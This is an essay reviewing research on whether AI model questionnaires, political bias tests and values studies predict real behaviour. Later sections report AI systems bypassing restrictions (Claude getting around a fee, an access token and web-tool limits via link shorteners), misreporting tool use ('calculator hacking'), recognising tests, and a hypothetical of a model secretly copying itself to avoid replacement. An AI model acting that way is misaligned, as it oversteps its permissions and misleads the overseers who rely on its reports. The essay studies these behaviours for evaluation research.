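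They compared the scores with how likely each model was to write certain replies to everyday questions. The questions came from 104 real chatbot conversations and requests for advice, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier research, people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, which linked the replies to values and traits. For each value or trait c, Song and colleagues calculated

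score(c) = average over questions of [average of ln P(reply given the question)]

using only the replies linked to c. They then compared how the scores and the questionnaires ranked the values and traits.

| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |

A model's answers to one questionnaire therefore predicted its answers to another much better than they predicted its likely replies to users. People's questionnaire answers, however, did help predict which replies they identified with.

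The probability scores have their own weaknesses. A long reply usually has a lower probability than a short one, so a value could score low just because its replies are long. Adjusting for length changed some of the correlations, but the gap remained. The results for individual traits are also unstable because each compares the order of only five items; they range from −0.50 to 0.90. A ready-made reply may also differ from anything the model would write itself.

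Song and colleagues next asked the models which value or trait each item measured. The models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaire statements but only 0.09 for the everyday replies, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false matches. The researchers then rewrote the statements to make their purpose less obvious, for example changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

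After the rewrite, the trait a statement measured explained 24% of the variation in a model's personality ratings, down from 49%. Grouping the statements at random would explain about 9%. The drop for values was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. So recognizable wording accounts for part of the consistency on the personality questionnaire, and possibly on the values questionnaire.

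Questionnaires may also overlap more for models than their names suggest. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models.

### Personas change self-descriptions more than behavior

Companies and researchers often tell a model to play a character, or persona, and a questionnaire is an easy way to check whether the model has adopted it. When Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-control but didn't reliably change how many risks the models took.

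Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 detailed characters to test whether a clearer identity would help self-reports predict behavior in a separate conversation. The characters made self-reports more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that had lacked a positive correlation between self-reports and behavior gained one, and the correlation weakened in the two models that had one.

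Song and colleagues used personas based on gender, age, education and politics, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in a European survey. On their similarity scale, 1 means the changes followed exactly the same pattern as the real differences and −1 means they followed the opposite pattern. The average was 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. For a right-wing persona, the figures were 0.70 and −0.69.

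The personas changed the reply probabilities, but not in the way the survey would predict, so a questionnaire is a poor test of whether a persona works. A company could give its assistant a cautious character, see it describe itself as cautious, and release a product that takes the same risks as before.

### Does a model know what decided its choice?

A self-description can also be about a single decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four kinds of model choose between two drugs, policies or software products, with and without extended reasoning. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

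Freedman and Toni estimated how much each attribute actually mattered from the model's choices on 400 other problems. If p is the probability of choosing option A, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the one that the model should name.

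In an invented example, efficacy has a weight of 1.0, safety 0.6 and durability 0.3, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety, two levels worse on durability and the same on the fourth attribute. The contributions are 1.0, 1.2 and −0.6, which gives A an 83% chance of being chosen. Safety contributes the most, although efficacy has a larger weight.

The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the attribute the models named matched the formula's answer only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four attributes. The models' answers were not arbitrary, since when one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

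In some of the mismatches, the top two contributions were nearly equal, as in the example, where a model that named efficacy would count as wrong. The named attribute differed from the formula's answer 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni tested whether a model's own explanation or a formula based on its past choices better identified the attribute that decided a new choice. They took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the prompt. The model's choice changed 59% of the time when they removed the formula's attribute, compared with 36% when they removed the one the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models sometimes chose differently when given the same prompt again. But the difference suggests that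 past choices are the better guide when the two disagree.

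## Why do evaluations of political bias disagree about the same models?

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored furthest left. Yet the same model had the best score of six for even-handedness in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Both results can be right, because the first test makes a model take political positions, while the second checks whether it gives both sides of American politics equally good help.

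Other studies of political bias conflict in similar ways. Some conflicts are about what models do, and others are about what "bias" means.

### Twenty-six models on the Political Compass

The Political Compass scores people from −10 to 10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Sakhawat and colleagues told each model to reply with one of the four permitted answers and no explanation. They gave each model the test ten times in fresh conversations and entered its answers on the official website to get its scores.

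All but one of the 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left of centre on economics and slightly authoritarian. Chance explained little of the variation in scores, since differences between models accounted for about 90% of it on the economic axis and 96% on the social axis.

The choice of questionnaire mattered more for some models. Grok 4 scored −0.4 on the Compass's economic scale, just left of centre, but 1.5 on a questionnaire called SapplyValues, where it was the only one of the 26 models on the economic right. The Compass's social scale is also a poor measure of models' positions on authority. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with those on the SapplyValues authority scale, but were closely related to those on the SapplyValues scale of cultural progressivism.

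Even a score at the centre is hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Random answers score at the centre on average, so a model too weak to understand the propositions can look moderate. Only 18 of the 62 propositions affect the economic score, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on just one of them moves it by about 1.1 points.

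Debevc and colleagues then gave eight small and medium-sized open models the test under 300 combinations of settings. Most leaned left-libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly influenced the scores.

Researchers disagree about whether this lean exists outside closed questions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that one assistant model wrote balanced text in response to all 84 open-ended political prompts in the study, and argues that forced-choice tests may create the lean because they don't allow balanced answers. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that many of the studies that found a lean have poor methods, but argues that the lean is real because so many studies found the same result.

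Agreement among many studies is weak evidence if most of them use the same format, because they could all share the same error. For example, Törnberg and Schimmel found a left lean in all six models they tested on both the Political Compass and a Pew Research Center quiz. Both are closed questionnaires, so results from other kinds of tasks are more informative.

### Left on a questionnaire, centrist in a referendum

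*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two tests based on Swiss politics. In the first, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views, on a four-point scale from yes to no. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. In the second, nine leading models voted yes or no in 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, after reading the government's short summary of each proposal. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

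Barmettler ordered Switzerland's six main parties from left to right. A negative rank correlation between that order and a model's agreement with each party means that agreement tends to fall toward the right. For the eight models in the final comparison, the correlation averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and 0.34 on the referenda. These models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party, on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda.

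Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has stated costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less, even if it has no particular objection to left-wing policies. This explanation fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large well. They voted yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, respectively, and both rejected progressive and conservative changes at similar rates. But it doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which voted yes about half the time.

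GPT-5.4 may have remembered the results. Its votes matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referenda, and its training data probably included news reports about many of them. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain the shift toward the centre, because knowing the outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But it very nearly does, because a model that always votes with the winning side will agree most with whichever party wins most often, which is more likely to be a centre party than one at either end.

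Barmettler checked whether models matched the outcome less often in referenda held after their release, and found no significant drop. But two of the models had only eight such votes each, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 75% to 62.5%, so memory remains a plausible explanation for part of the shift.

I also doubt that the two tests differ mainly in how abstract they are. One Smartvote question asks about a specific policy, whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the referendum summaries in the main comparison did not. The votes were only contextual choices, so they don't show how a model would act with real power over policy.

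The same answers can also support different conclusions, depending on how they are scored. When Barmettler placed the models on a map based on politicians' answers to Smartvote, the models' average position was closest to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and The Centre. When Barmettler used the same answers to calculate the models' agreement with each party, the Social Democrats and Greens usually had the highest agreement.

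Refusals and language also make results harder to compare. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main results because it refused to vote on 98% of the short German summaries, but it refused only 13% when given the full official text. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

### Giving both sides equal help

Anthropic's evaluation tests for political bias without needing to place a model on a political scale. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing points of view, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Other pairs ask for stories, jokes, analysis of evidence or an opinion.

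An AI grader reads both replies and judges whether the model engaged equally well with both requests (*even-handedness*), whether each reply mentions opposing views, and whether the model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

Four of the six models in Anthropic's comparison also took the Political Compass Test in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues:

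| Model | Even-handedness | Compass, economic | Compass, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 89% | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | −4.2 | −4.1 |

Gemini is the most even-handed model and also the furthest from the centre of the compass, while Llama is by far the least even-handed but closer to the centre than Gemini or GPT-5. Four models are too few to show how the two measures are related in general, but they do show that a model can pass one test and do badly on the other. A model could argue equally well for both sides when asked to and still consistently favour one side when asked to choose.

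In Anthropic's test, Llama mentioned opposing views in 31% of its replies, close to Grok's 34% and Sonnet's 35%, but these caveats did not make its treatment of the two sides equal. Llama also refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus and 3% for Sonnet, while Grok almost never refused.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and says system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. The test also covers only one reply to one short prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as the earlier Claude models.

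### Can a developer grade its own model?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the replies in Anthropic's main results, including its own. A grader might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own writing, or miss a slant that it shares. Anthropic also trained Claude to discuss controversial topics without taking sides, then designed the test that measures whether it does.

Anthropic responded to the first concern by having other models repeat part of the grading. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

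These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would still agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of them. Agreement of 92% is clearly better than that, but it leaves room for the graders to differ on many of the pairs that one of them would fail.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4, the model with the worst score. When one reply in a pair said only that the issue was complex, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair, while Claude failed it because that reply didn't answer the request. Llama's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats evasive replies.

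Agreement between graders doesn't rule out a bias they share. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) had three AI judges classify the political stance of other models' replies. The judges agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed more from the American and European judges than those two did from each other. A check using only Claude and GPT-5 could miss a bias common to American models.

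Still, I don't think Anthropic simply arranged for Claude to win. Two competitors scored slightly higher, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises developers' own benchmarks as proprietary and opaque, but that criticism doesn't apply well to Anthropic's test. In April, Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review. The more serious limitation is that a different grader would still apply Anthropic's definition of bias.

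### What models write when the user takes no side

In Anthropic's test, the user's request usually tells the model which side to help. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, examined what happens when the user leaves that choice to the model. They collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and replaced their topics with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. This produced about 2.5 million prompts, of which they used 636,000.

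Eight models available in November 2024 answered each prompt five times. Another model classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, with refusals in a separate category. On a human-labelled sample, the classifier almost never mistook support for opposition, but it often confused responses that were entirely on one side with responses that were mostly on that side.

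Every model had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues. A model has a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its texts about it fall into the same category, even if that category is "neutral". GPT-4o mini had a majority stance on 180 issues, and on 69 of them the stance was neutral. It usually wrote neutral texts about the ethics of abortion, but supported gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. Some of the one-sided results are what most people would want, because the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust.

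Röttger and colleagues looked for a partisan lean by comparing the texts with American voters' opinions on the 20 issues for which they had matching data. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, but the models wrote against it far more often than for it. The voters had volunteered their answers on a website, and the issues may not represent American politics as a whole. Even so, the results are evidence that the left lean does not come only from forcing models to choose, at least for models from 2024.

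The same study also shows that a model can have a lean and still help both sides. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for support, most of its texts were positive on 167 of the 212 issues, and when they asked for criticism, most were negative on 197. An evaluator who looked only at these requests would find the model fairly cooperative, while the neutral requests show which side it takes when nobody specifies one.

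A strong default lean can also make a model's help to each side less equal. The more often GPT-4o mini wrote entirely in favour of an issue by default, the less often it wrote entirely against it on request (a correlation of −0.65).

### Nine models and 24 disputes

Most of these tests reduce politics to left and right. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues that often don't fit that scale, including territorial disputes, the Arab Spring and China's treatment of minorities. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried four changes:

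- adding a brief argument against the model's stance
- adding arguments for both sides
- reversing the question, for example from "justified" to "unjustified"
- asking in the language of a country involved, where this applied

The stance stayed the same through every change in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55%. Each change alone altered fewer stances, from 12% for reversing the question to 24% for changing the language. Some of these stances would have changed anyway because the researchers used a temperature of 0.9, but they did not repeat the original questions as a control to measure how many.

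Models also differed in how often they changed their stance, with Grok 3 mini doing so on 5 issues and Mistral 7B on 19. A short counterargument reversed GPT-5's answer that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini's answers, for instance, favored Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

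Almost every direct question produced a stance, but many were about which side was justified and listed only two countries, so they were close to forced choices. Consistent answers aren't always a sign of bias either, since one question was whether women should have the same rights as men.

Whether models seem to agree depends partly on the topic. Barmettler found that Chinese and Western models gave similar answers about Swiss policy. Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most of the other models criticised it. These findings are compatible, because a company or government that wants to influence a model's answers about Tibet may have no interest in its answers about Swiss policy.

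### Which disagreements are about facts?

The table summarises the protocols.

| Protocol | What the model has to do | What counts as bias | Refusals | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | Agree or disagree with 62 propositions | Distance from the centre of the scale | Not among the options | Left-libertarian |
| Smartvote | Answer policy questions on a four-point scale | Agreeing more with parties on one side | Scored as the midpoint, or model excluded if too many | Centre-left |
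| Swiss referenda | Vote yes or no on 48 proposals | Agreeing more with parties on one side | Left out | Centrist, or against most changes |
| Paired prompts | Help two opposing sides | Better help for one side | Reported separately | Mostly even-handed |
| Direct questions on 24 issues | Say who or what is right | Taking a side | No separate rate | Takes sides, with about half the stances stable |
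| Writing tasks | Write about an issue without a specified side | The same stance in most texts | Separate category | One-sided on many issues, closer to Democrats |

Experiments could settle some of these conflicts. *The Neutral Mask* and *IssueBench* reached different conclusions about open-ended writing, but they used different models and prompts. Researchers could give one current model the same issues as forced choices, neutral writing tasks and paired requests, and see where a lean appears. They could also repeat the Swiss test with referenda held after the models' release to see how much of the apparent centrism comes from memory.

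Evaluations can disagree about the same model because they define bias differently, and more data would not settle which definition is right. GPT-4o mini tends to write in favor of gender-inclusive language, which is bias if a neutral model should take no side by default. Under Anthropic's definition, the model could still pass if it wrote an equally good text against such language when asked. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* proposes a third standard, that people on both sides of an issue should approve of a reply. A refusal may fail this standard even though it favors neither side.

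The right standard may also depend on the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses separate rules for factual questions, requests to argue one side, questions about what should happen and questions with a false premise. This seems sensible, because users who ask for a one-sided speech don't want balance, but those who ask whether a policy works should get the evidence.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias can't be well defined because neutrality has no clear definition. I think this is too pessimistic. Evaluators can measure whether a model gives Democrats and Republicans equally good help without deciding what perfect neutrality would be. But they can't call the model "unbiased" without saying which standard they used.

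Accuracy can conflict with some of these standards. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models trained to be accurate can seem biased when the facts favor one side of a political argument. It also reports that a US executive order requires companies that do business with the government to provide politically unbiased chatbots, but defines bias partly by the government's own positions on issues such as diversity programmes. A model that adopted those positions could count as unbiased under the order but fail a test of equal treatment.

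## How do test results compare with what models do in real use?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models showed moderate political bias when tested with emotionally charged prompts. But it estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in actual use show any sign of political bias.

### Moderate bias in the test, almost none in the traffic

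The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Each topic has five prompts: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt opens with "Our country is being invaded".

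Models answered in their own words, without web search. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The grading is strict, since even the replies OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

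OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real conversations. Both results can be right if charged political prompts are rare. Suppose they make up 0.05% of traffic, 20% of the replies to them are biased, and no other replies are. The overall rate is then

0.0005 × 0.20 = 0.0001 = 0.01%

The denominator in OpenAI's estimate is all responses, including recipes and computer code. Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT handles politics needs the biased share of its political replies, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of its traffic is political. These invented figures all give the same overall rate:

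| Political share of all prompts | Biased share of political replies | Biased share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |

The overall rate would also fall if people started using ChatGPT for more coding, even if its political answers stayed the same.

OpenAI's upper limit of 0.01% for biased ChatGPT replies could still allow many of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic at billions of prompts a day. If ChatGPT sends two billion replies a day, 0.01% is 200,000. The true number could be much lower, because OpenAI gives only an upper limit. It does not give its sample size or the score at which a reply counts as biased. Even if it found no biased replies, it would need a sample of about 30,000 replies to support that limit.

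The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. This doesn't contradict the traffic estimate, because the Post asked only political questions. The result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's test, which also counts one-sided coverage as bias, but OpenAI tested earlier models.

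OpenAI makes the same distinction in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated error rates on a sample that resembles real use.

### What Claude expresses in ordinary conversations

Researchers can look for values in past conversations instead of writing questions about them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on facts.

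Claude then labeled the values in each conversation. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

Claude expressed 3,307 different values in the conversations studied. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. Strong resistance typically came when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

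These results are hard to compare with those from a questionnaire. A forced-choice question can test whether a model puts honesty above loyalty, but few users need Claude to choose between them. Labels like "clarity" and "thoroughness" describe good work more than a moral outlook. Counting how often a value appears also doesn't show which value Claude would put first in a conflict. The closest comparison is with conversations in which Claude resisted the user, where it stated ethical principles more openly.

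The values Claude expresses also depend on the user. Claude expressed a value the user had also expressed in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, but in only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. These counts don't show whether Claude was being sycophantic or responding sensibly to what the user cares about. Claude also assigned the value labels, and it may tend to find helpfulness in its own replies. Human reviewers judged that the labels fit the conversations 98.8% of the time, so the labels were reasonable, but another model might have picked different ones.

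In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* applied a similar method to 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The researchers merged the values into 339 groups and looked for groups that tended to appear together. Four scales, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigor, accounted for 15% of the variation.

After adjustment for the task, the topic and the user's values, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Opus 4.7 is therefore more cautious on average, but this difference is little help in predicting any one reply.

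Claude's responses also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of it. An evaluator who tests only in English would miss these differences.

Outside researchers seldom get data on real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of real conversations, with Claude reading a sample and answering the researchers' questions about each conversation. Researchers could use the same approach to count how often Claude takes a side when a user asks about abortion.

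### The chatbot is more than the model

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a research studio called Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. Convovo queried the models through their programming interfaces, and OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

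A study using real ChatGPT accounts gives that reply some support. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through the participants' own accounts. In one question, the user cares most about the cost of living and asks whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions like this.

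The wording of the prompts is at least as likely as the product to explain the difference between 97% and 0.3%. The studio's prompt ruled out a balanced answer, while the Princeton questions allowed one. Sending the studio's prompt through ChatGPT accounts would help separate the two effects.

The Princeton researchers also measured the effect of ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's earlier conversations. They sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and used the difference between the two answers without memory to subtract ordinary variation. Memory increased the difference in slant between answers by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

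That effect is small compared with the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, where a single sentence about the user's politics changed which party's voters the models resembled. Real users may rarely state their politics so plainly, and the Princeton study also used different questions. The results are preliminary. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the baseline user was not anonymous.

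A model can answer differently in a chat product than through the programming interface, even without memory. Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory turned off and, where possible, tools such as web search turned off too. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, but also of social bias and sycophancy. Through the programming interface, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often.

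Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the temperature and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap between test results and real use. Some of the gap may arise because the tested version of a model differs from the one in the product, since companies don't disclose exactly which version their products use.

An evaluator can't correct for the difference between tests and real use by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user pursued conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface as it did in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in ChatGPT. Each condition had only 14 conversations, but the differences went in the same direction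 whichever grader scored them. One programming interface also gave opposite results two months apart, so a test can become outdated even when the model's name stays the same.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Models could also behave differently because they recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. A list of political propositions with four permitted answers probably looks just as much like a test, though the study did not include one.

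A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily reason about being tested while it answers. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

None of this shows that models change their political answers when they recognize a test. To find out, an evaluator could ask the same question in a questionnaire and during an ordinary conversation. The conversation would also change the context, so the evaluator would need a third version that uses the same conversation but tells the model it is a test.

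### Asking what an agent would do

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites while carrying out tasks. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

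An evaluator could have asked Claude in advance whether it would bypass a restriction. But few evaluators would think to ask about link shorteners, and a model answering a questionnaire isn't in the middle of a task that the restriction is blocking.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues generally against relying on such questions. An agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that supplies information, stores notes and carries out the model's commands. Evaluators who judge an agent by questionnaire assume that the model's answers predict its behavior inside the scaffold. The paper gives four reasons to doubt this.

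Questionnaires and agent tasks differ first in their input. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow, and must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have to notice that it mattered. The agent's output also differs, because it builds its own plan from small commands that can each look harmless. It then reacts to the results of each step, whereas a questionnaire usually gets a single answer. Finally, the scaffold can prompt the agent to plan and remember, which changes how it reaches a decision.

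These differences are real, but they don't show how far models' answers diverge from their actions. Much of the evidence in the paper concerns ability. For example, one model with tools answered 27.3% of questions involving dates correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools, but this comparison doesn't measure either model's values. The strongest evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents that they usually refused in chat. That is a good reason not to judge an agent by its chat refusals. However, refusing in chat is also behavior, so the result doesn't directly test whether a model's answers about a hypothetical situation predict its actions.

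A questionnaire that underestimates how often agents misbehave could still rank models correctly if it made them all look safer by the same amount. Researchers would have to measure whether it does. Laboratory results are mixed. Stated preferences closely predicted donation advice in the experiments by Slama and colleagues, but most of the self-descriptions in Contreras's study did not predict how people rated the models' replies.

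The argument therefore supports distrusting a questionnaire about something as broad as safety until someone has checked its results against how agents behave. It doesn't establish that a model's answers never predict agents' behavior, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question open. Researchers could test this with their example by describing the replacement to a model in a question, putting the same information in the inbox of an agent based on that model, and comparing how often the model says it would copy itself with how often the agent tries.

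### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has developed a way to test a new model on realistic conversations without writing any. It takes a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. AI graders measure how often the new replies contain misbehavior, and this rate serves as a forecast for real use. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

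Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about using a tool. They settled their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replay forecasts were best at detecting large changes. When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only banned content, and on those categories it was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replay was right 92% of the time. Replay's median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

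Replay did less well against the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no more accurate on average, mainly because many rates had barely changed. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in eight.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, no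 forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Replay also gives the model few signs that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

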